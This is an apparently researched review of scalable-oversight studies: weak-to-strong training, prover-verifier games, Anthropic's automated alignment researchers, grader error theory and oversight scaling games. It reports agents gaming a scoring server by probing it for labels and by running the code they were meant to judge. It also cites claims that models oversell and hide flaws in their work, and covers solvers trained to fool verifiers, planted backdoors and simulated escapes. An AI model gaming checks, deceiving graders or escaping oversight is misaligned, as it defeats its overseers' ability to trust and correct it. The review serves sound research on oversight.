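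The experiment was easier than real oversight in that participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which tactics worked. Nobody could give that feedback to a supervisor of superhuman work. The researchers also left out the best of the five participants in each group, because those two outperformed the chatbot without help. They did not train the chatbot on the participants' judgements, so the experiment tested the judging that a production grader does but not the training that follows.

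Confidence was a poor indicator of accuracy. Even when the four participants' combined vote had the highest confidence the scale allowed, it was wrong on 19% of the exam questions and 12% of the story questions. Without an answer key, they would have had no way to tell which of these answers were wrong.

The chatbot and the scores are out of date, but the design would still work for a production grader. Leike pointed out in his 2024 talk that the design has a limit, because at some point there will be no better expert to hire. He was more hopeful about planting flaws, as OpenAI did for CriticGPT. The researcher then knows that the altered version is probably worse without knowing how good the original was, though natural-looking flaws are hard to make.

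### Weak-to-strong training and PGR

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels and then had it label new examples, where it made many mistakes. They trained a much larger model on those flawed labels, and separately trained the larger model on correct labels to estimate the best it could do.

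Their measure is performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (trained model − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the large model trained on correct labels gets 80%, and the large model trained on the supervisor's labels gets 70%. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is 10/20, or 0.5. It would be 0 if the model trained on the supervisor's labels did no better than the supervisor, and 1 if it did as well as the model trained on correct labels.

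A student can outperform its supervisor in these experiments because it may already understand the task. A model that can write complicated code probably has some idea of whether code does what the user asked. The labels then only need to show which question the researchers want answered, and the student may learn to answer it correctly instead of copying the supervisor's mistakes. Similarly, Young's theory of why RLAIF works relies on knowledge the model already has.

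Burns and colleagues tried this on three kinds of task.

| Task | PGR with plain training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student for trusting its own confident answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to about 0.4 or more when the two models were closer in size | Training a series of models of increasing size |
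| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people preferred | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | First training the student on the conversations without the preference labels |

The third task, reward modelling, is the closest to production grading, where developers often train a reward model on an AI grader's comparisons. With the 60% and 80% in the example above, a PGR of 0.1 would leave the trained model at 62%. Training on the conversations first added 0.1 to 0.2 to the PGR. Burns and colleagues couldn't explain why reward modelling went so much worse than the language questions.

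The chess remedy directly tests the induction that the first-step view needs. A small model labelled data for a slightly larger one, which labelled data for the next, and so on. This helped considerably in chess, but in early trials it helped only a little on the language questions and not at all on reward modelling. DeepSeek later completed two automated rounds with its proof grader, so the method can work outside chess, but its failure on reward modelling is a reason not to assume that it will.

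When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's true accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR on reward modelling by about 0.05, but finding the peak required correct labels. Mahmoud and colleagues' policy had the same problem when GPT-4o-mini graded it.

Leike, who worked on the experiment, took the poor result as some evidence that ordinary human feedback won't scale to models smarter than the people rating them. He said this was an argument by analogy, since people differ from small models. He also said that human raters in 2024 could still usually tell whether a chatbot's answer was good.

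Burns and colleagues thought the analogy might even be too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say and could learn to reproduce their mistakes, whereas these students had not been trained to imitate small models. The students had also been trained on human-written text about many of the test subjects, and no such text will exist for superhuman knowledge. The experiment also stopped at the reward model and did not train a policy against it, which is the stage at which many rubric graders failed.

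Burns and colleagues distinguish their approach from scalable oversight, which is meant to improve the supervision. In weak-to-strong training, researchers accept poor supervision and hope that the model will generalise beyond it. Production training can involve both approaches, so a good policy doesn't prove that its grader was good.

### A small grader that made solutions easier to check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used a weak grader, or verifier, to try to get a strong model to write solutions that people could check. The problems were grade-school maths, and the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the strong model's.

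The solver played two roles. In the helpful role it had to convince the verifier of a correct solution, and in the sneaky role it had to convince the verifier of a wrong one. Its reward depended on how far the verifier's score for a solution exceeded the average score of the solver's attempts at that problem. A helpful solution 0.8 points above the average earned +0.8 if it was correct and −0.8 if it was wrong, and the signs were reversed for the sneaky role. Any solution at or below the average got −1, even a correct one. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions, so its training data contained the tricks that had fooled earlier verifiers.

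People then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. As the rounds went on, they judged the helpful solutions more accurately and more quickly. When the researchers instead trained a solver only to get the right answer, its later solutions were largely unintelligible, though still correct, and people became slower and less accurate at judging them.

Leike was surprised that training against such a small model helped people at all. But sneaky solutions that were harder for the verifier to catch were also harder for people, though this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

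The verifier also became harder to exploit. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate solvers only to fool it. After the first round, none of these solvers succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier a hundredth of the solver's size. A verifier a thousandth of the solver's size remained vulnerable until about the fifth round. The rubric graders that policies exploited had no comparable training against an opponent.

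A verifier as large as the solver didn't become more robust over the rounds, and the solver trained with it was accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky solver can predict the mistakes of a model much like itself, although they couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings. A verifier a tenth the size of the usual one also failed, perhaps because it couldn't follow the maths.

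The reward used the known answer to every problem, so the weak grader did not supervise correctness on its own. The verifier added pressure to be clear. The 45-second limit also substituted for harder problems, since the people could have checked grade-school maths with more time. The result is still good evidence that a weak grader can save human time, which is what Shlegeris asks for.

Training for clarity made the helpful solver less accurate than the one trained only for right answers, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. Leike blamed this on making the solver think and explain in the same text, and suggested letting it think first and then write a readable solution. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes a similar approach, which leaves an already trained solver unchanged and trains a second model to translate its solutions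 into a form that is easy to check.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

By 2026, AI agents could do weak-to-strong research themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. Each copy had its own workspace and a slightly different starting suggestion. The copies shared findings on a forum and could submit their predictions to a server that returned a performance gap recovered (PGR) score.

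The supervisor and student were small open models from Alibaba, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred, the type of task on which Burns and colleagues had got their weakest results. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

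Anthropic then applied the two best methods to tasks that the agents hadn't used to develop them.

| Method | Chat preferences | Judging maths solutions | Judging code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second best | Not given in the summary | 0.75 | Below 0 |

The 0.47 on code was about double the human baseline, while the second method made the student worse than its weak teacher. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full report by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, explains that the second method relied heavily on what the student could already do without training, and the student was much weaker at judging code than maths.

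The maths and code results are better evidence than the 0.97, because the agents could submit as often as they liked and so were partly fitting their methods to the test. Some also cheated. One changed its prediction on a single example, resubmitted, and worked out the correct label from whether the PGR rose. On the maths task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the teacher. Others ran the code they were supposed to judge. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues admit that none of them had predicted the tricks and that the agents found new ones after each fix.

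Several of the successful methods got better performance from the student by relying less on the teacher. One, which the report calls EM Posterior, estimated how likely the teacher was to be wrong about each pair of answers and gave more weight to the untrained student's own preference where the teacher looked unreliable. It then retrained the student on the corrected labels and repeated the process. This is sensible when the student's judgments are more accurate than the teacher's and the student has no incentive to mislead. It would be riskier with a strong model whose own preferences were what a developer needed to check.

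### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training systems and data comparing the helpfulness of chat answers. The best configuration improved the result on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Anthropic's summary describes this method as the agents' most effective, but the full report identifies it as EM Posterior, which had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the small models. If the full report is right, Anthropic has not published a production trial of the most effective method, which reached 0.97.

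Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that EM Posterior failed because they didn't draw out the model's knowledge, and they don't think the method is fundamentally limited. It needs the untrained model to have clear preferences of its own, and on the production data these were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers had measured them crudely, by making the model choose A or B in a single token. Letting it reason first might have revealed stronger preferences, but they didn't try that.

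That is a fair defence of the method, and one null result from testing one idea can't show that weak-to-strong training fails in production. But the first-step view still lacks the evidence it most needs. Both accounts acknowledge that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the data and models they were developed on, so a developer can't assume that a method with a high PGR on a 4-billion-parameter model will work as well in its own products.

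In Anthropic's follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 reduce ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy, that public benchmarks can measure. The agents succeeded on open models with up to 72 billion parameters. The researchers contrast these easier problems with hard-to-supervise ones such as scalable oversight, where flawed human judgement could let an automated researcher's mistakes through. In *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Anthropic says it plans further work on production-grade models.

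### Whether such results carry over to superhuman work

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that AI models often oversell their work and hide its problems, mostly on large or difficult tasks. In the comments, one reader suggested building more automatically scored research tasks like Anthropic's to train AI models to do alignment research. Readers disagreed over whether such experiments could help.

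A commenter objected that this works only while people can produce better results than the models, because those results show how well a model could do. Once models surpass people at research, people become the weak supervisor and can no longer reliably tell how good a piece of work is, or whether the model is performing as well as it can.

A defender of the approach thought this confused scalable oversight with elicitation, or getting a model to use abilities it already has. Elicitation methods that need little or no supervision could keep working on superhuman models, and researchers could develop them on tasks with known answers before applying them to tasks without. The sceptic accepted that the methods might scale, but didn't see how building more environments for other tasks would solve the problem.

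The denominator of PGR includes the strong ceiling, which researchers find by training on correct labels. On work that nobody can label, they can't calculate PGR and would have to trust a method because it had succeeded elsewhere, which is risky. Anthropic's second-best method did well on maths but did harm on code, and researchers could not have detected the harm without correct labels for the code.

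Cotra was more hopeful. She started by assuming that if a technique lets less capable people match experts, it has a good chance of still working beyond the level of the best experts. She required that the technique never have drawn on the experts' knowledge and that similar techniques have worked in several fields. The second condition is demanding, and Anthropic's best method only partly meets it.

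The defender also pointed out that some superhuman tasks have objective answers, such as predicting the results of research. These tasks could make a good test for production graders. A grader could rate competing predictions before an experiment, when no person can reliably say which is right, and the experiment would later show which was. The test would not work for questions that no future event will settle.

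*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* treats this lack of ground truth as the main reason overseeing smarter systems is hard, and concludes that current models haven't really posed the problem yet. Research mathematics is now at least a partial exception, since few people can judge most of the manuscripts OpenAI released in October.

The sneaky solver was the only strong model in these experiments that was trying to fool its supervisor. Leike argues that solving elicitation would also do much to solve deception. If bad behaviour is easier to spot than to hide, a monitor that uses its full abilities should catch it in a policy of similar size. But a developer would first have to know that the monitor was using its full abilities, which is hard to measure on work that humans can't judge because the same labels are missing.

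## What a grader can add when it is no stronger than the model it grades

Production grading should be judged by how many of the answers the grader accepts are right, not by whether the grader is more capable than the policy, as sceptics do when they object that it often isn't. Suppose a policy gets 60 of 100 problems right and a grader decides which answers to accept. Training makes answers like the accepted ones more likely, whether or not they are right.

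| Grader | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells right from wrong fairly well | 48 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 80% |
| Shares most of the policy's mistakes | 48 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 60% |
| Solves 40% of the problems itself, with mistakes unlike the policy's | 24 of 60 | 2 of 40 | 92% |
| Solves 70% of the problems itself, and makes the policy's mistakes on the rest | 60 of 60 | 30 of 40 | 67% |

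The grader that accepts 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones is useless, because the answers it selects are no better than the policy's answers overall. The graders that solve 40% and 70% of the problems accept any answer that matches their own. The 40% grader makes the better selection, even though it is worse at the task than the policy, because it seldom arrives at the same wrong answer as the policy (here, one time in twenty). The 70% grader is better at the task than the policy, but it accepts every mistake the two have in common.

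The rule behind the table is short:

odds that an accepted answer is right = odds that any answer is right × (share of right answers accepted / share of wrong answers accepted)

For the grader in the first row, that is 60/40 × 80/30 = 4, or four right answers for every wrong one.

The table makes the weak grader look slightly better than it is. The grader rejects most of the right answers, and a real one would mostly solve the easy problems, so the policy would learn little about the hard ones. The acceptance rates also shift during training, as the policy learns which wrong answers the grader accepts.

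Measuring these rates requires ground truth. Without it, a developer sees only how many answers the grader accepts. The grader in the first row accepts 60 of 100, as would a perfect grader or one that picked 60 at random. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) says that most evaluation systems either treat the grader's marks as the truth or correct them with rules of thumb, and proposes building both error rates into any estimate of a model's quality. It also allows for error rates that differ between kinds of output. The main worry here is that a rate measured on checkable work may not hold on work that nobody can check.

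### Where the ability to separate answers comes from

A grader can have information the policy lacks, such as a reference answer or a hidden source. It can use more computing power to check an answer than the policy used to write it, as DeepSeek's grader did by reading each proof many times. It can use a rubric to split a judgement into smaller ones. It can also make different mistakes from the policy.

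A grader can also add information by using tools. If it runs a program and the program crashes, it has information that neither model had before. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines the ordinary AI grader as a function that maps an answer and a fixed context to a verdict, and contrasts it with graders that reach a verdict through an explicit process of checking.

Reference answers and tools give the grader outside information, while extra computing power and smaller questions only help it make better use of what it already has. Theory covers the second case more fully.

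### The generation–verification gap

Song and colleagues write the gap between a policy f and a grader g as

gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g's scores) − J(f)

where J is the average true quality of the answers. The first grader in the table has a gap of 20 percentage points, and the one that shares the policy's mistakes has a gap of zero. For a round of training to help, the policy's answers must vary in quality, the grader's scores must be informative, and the retrained model must closely reproduce the reweighted answers. If the weights correlate positively with true quality on every question, the gap is certain to be positive. The improvement from training is then at least the gap minus whatever the retraining loses.

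Those conditions don't include the grader's strength, but it mattered in the experiments. Song and colleagues varied the grader and the policy separately, and found that the gap grew with the grader's training compute and shrank with the policy's. They think a better policy's mistakes are harder to detect. A small model checking a larger one did not reliably produce a gap.

Even an easy check can be too hard for a small model. A 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba solved 8.8% of four-by-four sudokus, and filtering its own answers raised that by 17 percentage points. Filtering did not improve the 7-billion-parameter version's results.

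When a model graded itself, retrained and graded itself again, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, whatever the model's size. The model became more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. Song and colleagues suspect that it failed to recognise correct answers it rarely wrote. Combining several ways of asking the same model for its verdict helped somewhat. For the 72-billion-parameter model, three methods had gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points separately, and keeping only the answers that passed all three raised the gap to 3.7 points.

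Song and colleagues found no useful gap on trivia questions and concluded that a model either knows a fact or doesn't. *The Future of Facts* revises that conclusion. Its researchers taught eight models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it, and when they were later trained on unrelated material, recall declined before recognition did. The gap therefore appears for facts that a model has seen a few times and disappears for familiar ones. Tests of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers fit the same pattern.

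The researchers then changed some of the facts. When asked a question, the models gave the new answer, but when asked to check an answer, they accepted both the old and the new one. A grader like this would pass an outdated answer that it would not give itself.

### Sharpening what the model already knows

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains how a model can improve by grading itself without any new information, a process it calls sharpening. Suppose a model writes the correct answer to a question 40% of the time and three different wrong answers 20% of the time each. Training that moves all the probability onto its most likely answer makes it right every time. If its most likely answer had been wrong, the same training would have made it wrong every time.

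In the version they analyse mathematically, the model's score for an answer is just the logarithm of the probability it gives that answer:

r(y | x) = log π(y | x)

So the theorems don't directly cover a grader that reads a constitution or a rubric. They concern how many sampled answers sharpening needs, and this depends on coverage:

C = average over questions of 1 / π(likeliest answer | x)

If the likeliest answer has a probability of 2% on every question, C is 50.

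The first theorem sets a minimum number of samples for any method that can only sample answers and look up their probabilities. For the hardest classes of model, this minimum grows roughly in proportion to C, and with 1/ε², where ε is the share of questions on which the method may fail. A second theorem shows that sampling many answers to each question, keeping the most likely one, and training on the kept answers comes close to this minimum, assuming the trained model is flexible enough to reproduce the distribution of those answers. The theorem for reinforcement learning makes a similar assumption. It also requires that the most likely answer be more probable than any other by a fixed margin, and that the candidate models not differ too much from the original.

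The theorems don't establish whether the most likely answer is correct. In experiments with seven models on six tasks, picking the most likely of 50 sampled answers often beat the usual method of choosing the most likely word at each step. A method that often helps is good enough for a developer who wants a better product, but sharpening also entrenches any mistake the model favours, which is a serious limit for oversight.

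### How many human labels a grader can replace

Developers also use graders to measure how good a model is, and the known limits on this use are stricter. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) considers a developer who has a few ground-truth labels and unlimited AI marks, and wants an unbiased estimate of how often the policy is right. The developer can compare the grader's marks with the truth on the labelled sample, work out how far the grader is off, and correct the rest.

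Their first theorem says that adding the AI marks is worth at most as much as multiplying the number of true labels by

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the grader's marks and the truth. It assumes pass-or-fail marks, a random sample, and no model of which questions the grader gets wrong. The main theorem adds that the grader marks at least half the answers correctly, but no larger a share than the policy gets right. Then ρ² is at most one half and the multiplier is at most two. A developer who needed 1,000 true labels would still need at least 500.

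The first grader in the table marks 76 of 100 answers correctly while the policy gets only 60 right, so the main theorem doesn't apply to it. But its correlation with the truth is 0.5, which gives a multiplier of 1.33, so the developer would still need 750 labels. Using the same grader to select answers raised the share of right ones from 60% to 80%. The theorem concerns evaluation, which requires knowing how far off the marks are. It doesn't limit training, because selection only requires marks that tend to favor right answers.

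The limit can be higher when checking is much easier than answering, because the grader's marks can then be right far more often than the policy's answers. An extension of the result gives a maximum multiplier of four for a grader that makes half as many mistakes as the policy. Stratified sampling, which draws labels separately from different kinds of question, might also help, though it rarely did much better in Dorner and colleagues' tests. In their main experiments, on a multiple-choice test and a chatbot test, the multiplier passed two only when a leading model of the time judged a much weaker one.

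Another of their results does bear on training. If a grader marks several models on yes-or-no questions by comparing their answers with its own, and each model gets right everything the grader does and more, the grader will rank the best model last. This happens because each additional correct answer differs from the grader's and is marked wrong. A policy trained on those marks would learn to copy the grader's mistakes.

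### When the grader and the policy make the same mistakes

How alike are the mistakes of real models? Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this. Raw agreement is misleading, since two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. They therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance:

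similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Their version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of how confident each model was.

Nine judges then marked written answers to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. This happened even when the judge was ten times the size of the model it graded. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its relative Qwen2.5-7B, which had got 41% right in a multiple-choice version of the test, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which had got 51% right. If Qwen2.5-7B's written answers were about as accurate as its multiple-choice ones, the judge accepted at least half of the wrong ones.

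The same researchers repeated the weak-to-strong experiments of Burns and colleagues, with supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion. Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed from the supervisor's. The student got some questions wrong even after training on correct labels, although the supervisor could answer them. A student trained on the supervisor's labels got 42% of these questions right, so the smaller model's labels added something that correct labels had not. However, these supervisors were weak only in size. They had already trained on the task, and on average they began about four points more accurate than the students.

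In a comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice tests of models that are now old. If the trend still holds, using a grader from another company offers less protection against shared mistakes each year.

### Several graders at once

Combining graders should help if they make different mistakes. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Judging the Judges*, using rubric training with a 4-billion-parameter policy. The open-weight graders were far larger than the policy, so the experiment tests the value of independent mistakes but provides little evidence about weak graders.

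On HealthBench, averaging two graders' scores worked less well than using the better grader alone. Policies trained on scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 separately got 29.6% and 33.8% respectively, while a policy trained on the average of the two graders' scores got 30.7%. That rose to 34.7% when the researchers ignored the roughly 5% of answers on which the graders disagreed most, by giving each one the average score for its question so that it had no effect on training. The best arrangement paired DeepSeek-V3.1 with GPT-4o-mini, gave more weight to whichever was more confident, and ignored strong disagreements. It scored 36.4%, against 33.9% for the best single grader. On GPQA-Diamond, the gain was 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

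Scores were sensitive to the cutoff for disagreement. On a subset of 1,000 HealthBench questions, the first pair scored 33.0% with the best cutoff but 27.3% with a slightly looser one, below the 31.4% it scored without ignoring anything. A drop this sharp suggests that luck in individual training runs explains part of the result.

Ignoring disagreements can also weaken oversight. Liu, Harrington and colleagues warn that it may remove the cases in which one grader correctly notices a safety problem and the other misses it. DeepSeek's proof grading did nearly the opposite, letting a few confirmed faults outweigh many readings in which graders found none, but neither rule helps with a mistake that all the graders share.

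### Small graders that train larger policies

In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a grader smaller than the policy, with 1.7 billion parameters to the policy's 4 billion. Its verdicts on rubric criteria reached a macro-F1 of only 0.44 against GPT-4o's marks. A probe, which is a simple classifier, reached 0.84 when trained on the grader's internal activations, recorded as it read the question, the answer and the criterion. The activations evidently contained information about the answers that the verdicts did not reflect.

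The probe also worked in training, raising the policy's score on science rubrics from 23.2% to 64.3%. Training with an 8-billion-parameter grader that wrote out its verdicts raised the score to 59.4%, and grading took more than ten times as long. Probes on larger models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, agreed with GPT-4o slightly more often on a fixed set of answers, but the policies trained with them scored lower, at 58.8% and 50.6%. Xie and colleagues think the larger probes gave too many answers nearly the same high score, which left the policy little to learn from.

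The supervision was stronger than the grader's size suggests. GPT-4o supplied the 3,766 marks used to fit the probe for training, at a cost of about $2.43, and a stronger model wrote the rubrics using reference answers. GPT-4o also scored the finished policies, but two checks don't depend on it. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 33.5% to 38.8%, and in blind comparisons, members of the research team preferred the trained policy to the untrained one in 72 of 100 cases. They did not compare it with the policy trained by the larger grader.

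### Wide gaps in ability

A good rubric may make up for a modest difference in ability. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates what happens when the difference is large. Language models played four games in which an overseer tries to defeat an opponent that is trying to escape oversight. In one, the overseer judges a three-round debate. In another, it looks for a backdoor (a hidden malicious function) in a program. The other two are the party game Mafia and a simulated escape from an AI company.

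Every model received an Elo rating for each role in each game. An overseer rated E_G beats an opponent rated E_H with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Engels and colleagues then estimated how these ratings rise with general ability, which they measured by each model's score on a public site where people compare chatbots. A 400-point lead on that site means people prefer the higher-scoring model in about ten of eleven comparisons.

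In debate, encouragingly, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at winning over the judge. But at a general gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate was only 51.7%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin, and it settles at about 50% as the gap widens. At the same 400-point gap, success rates were 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the simulated escape, though guessing would almost never succeed in those games.

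These figures already include the chain of graders that the first-step view depends on. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best odds of success. Adding steps makes each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. If each of five steps works 90% of the time, the whole chain works 59% of the time.

The games are simplified, and the opponents were models told to play a part rather than trained to deceive. Many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. Among the backdoors that worked, those from more capable models were no harder to detect. The debate judge also had no tools or source to consult, so the 51.7% comes from an overseer without the kinds of help that made graders of modest ability useful elsewhere.
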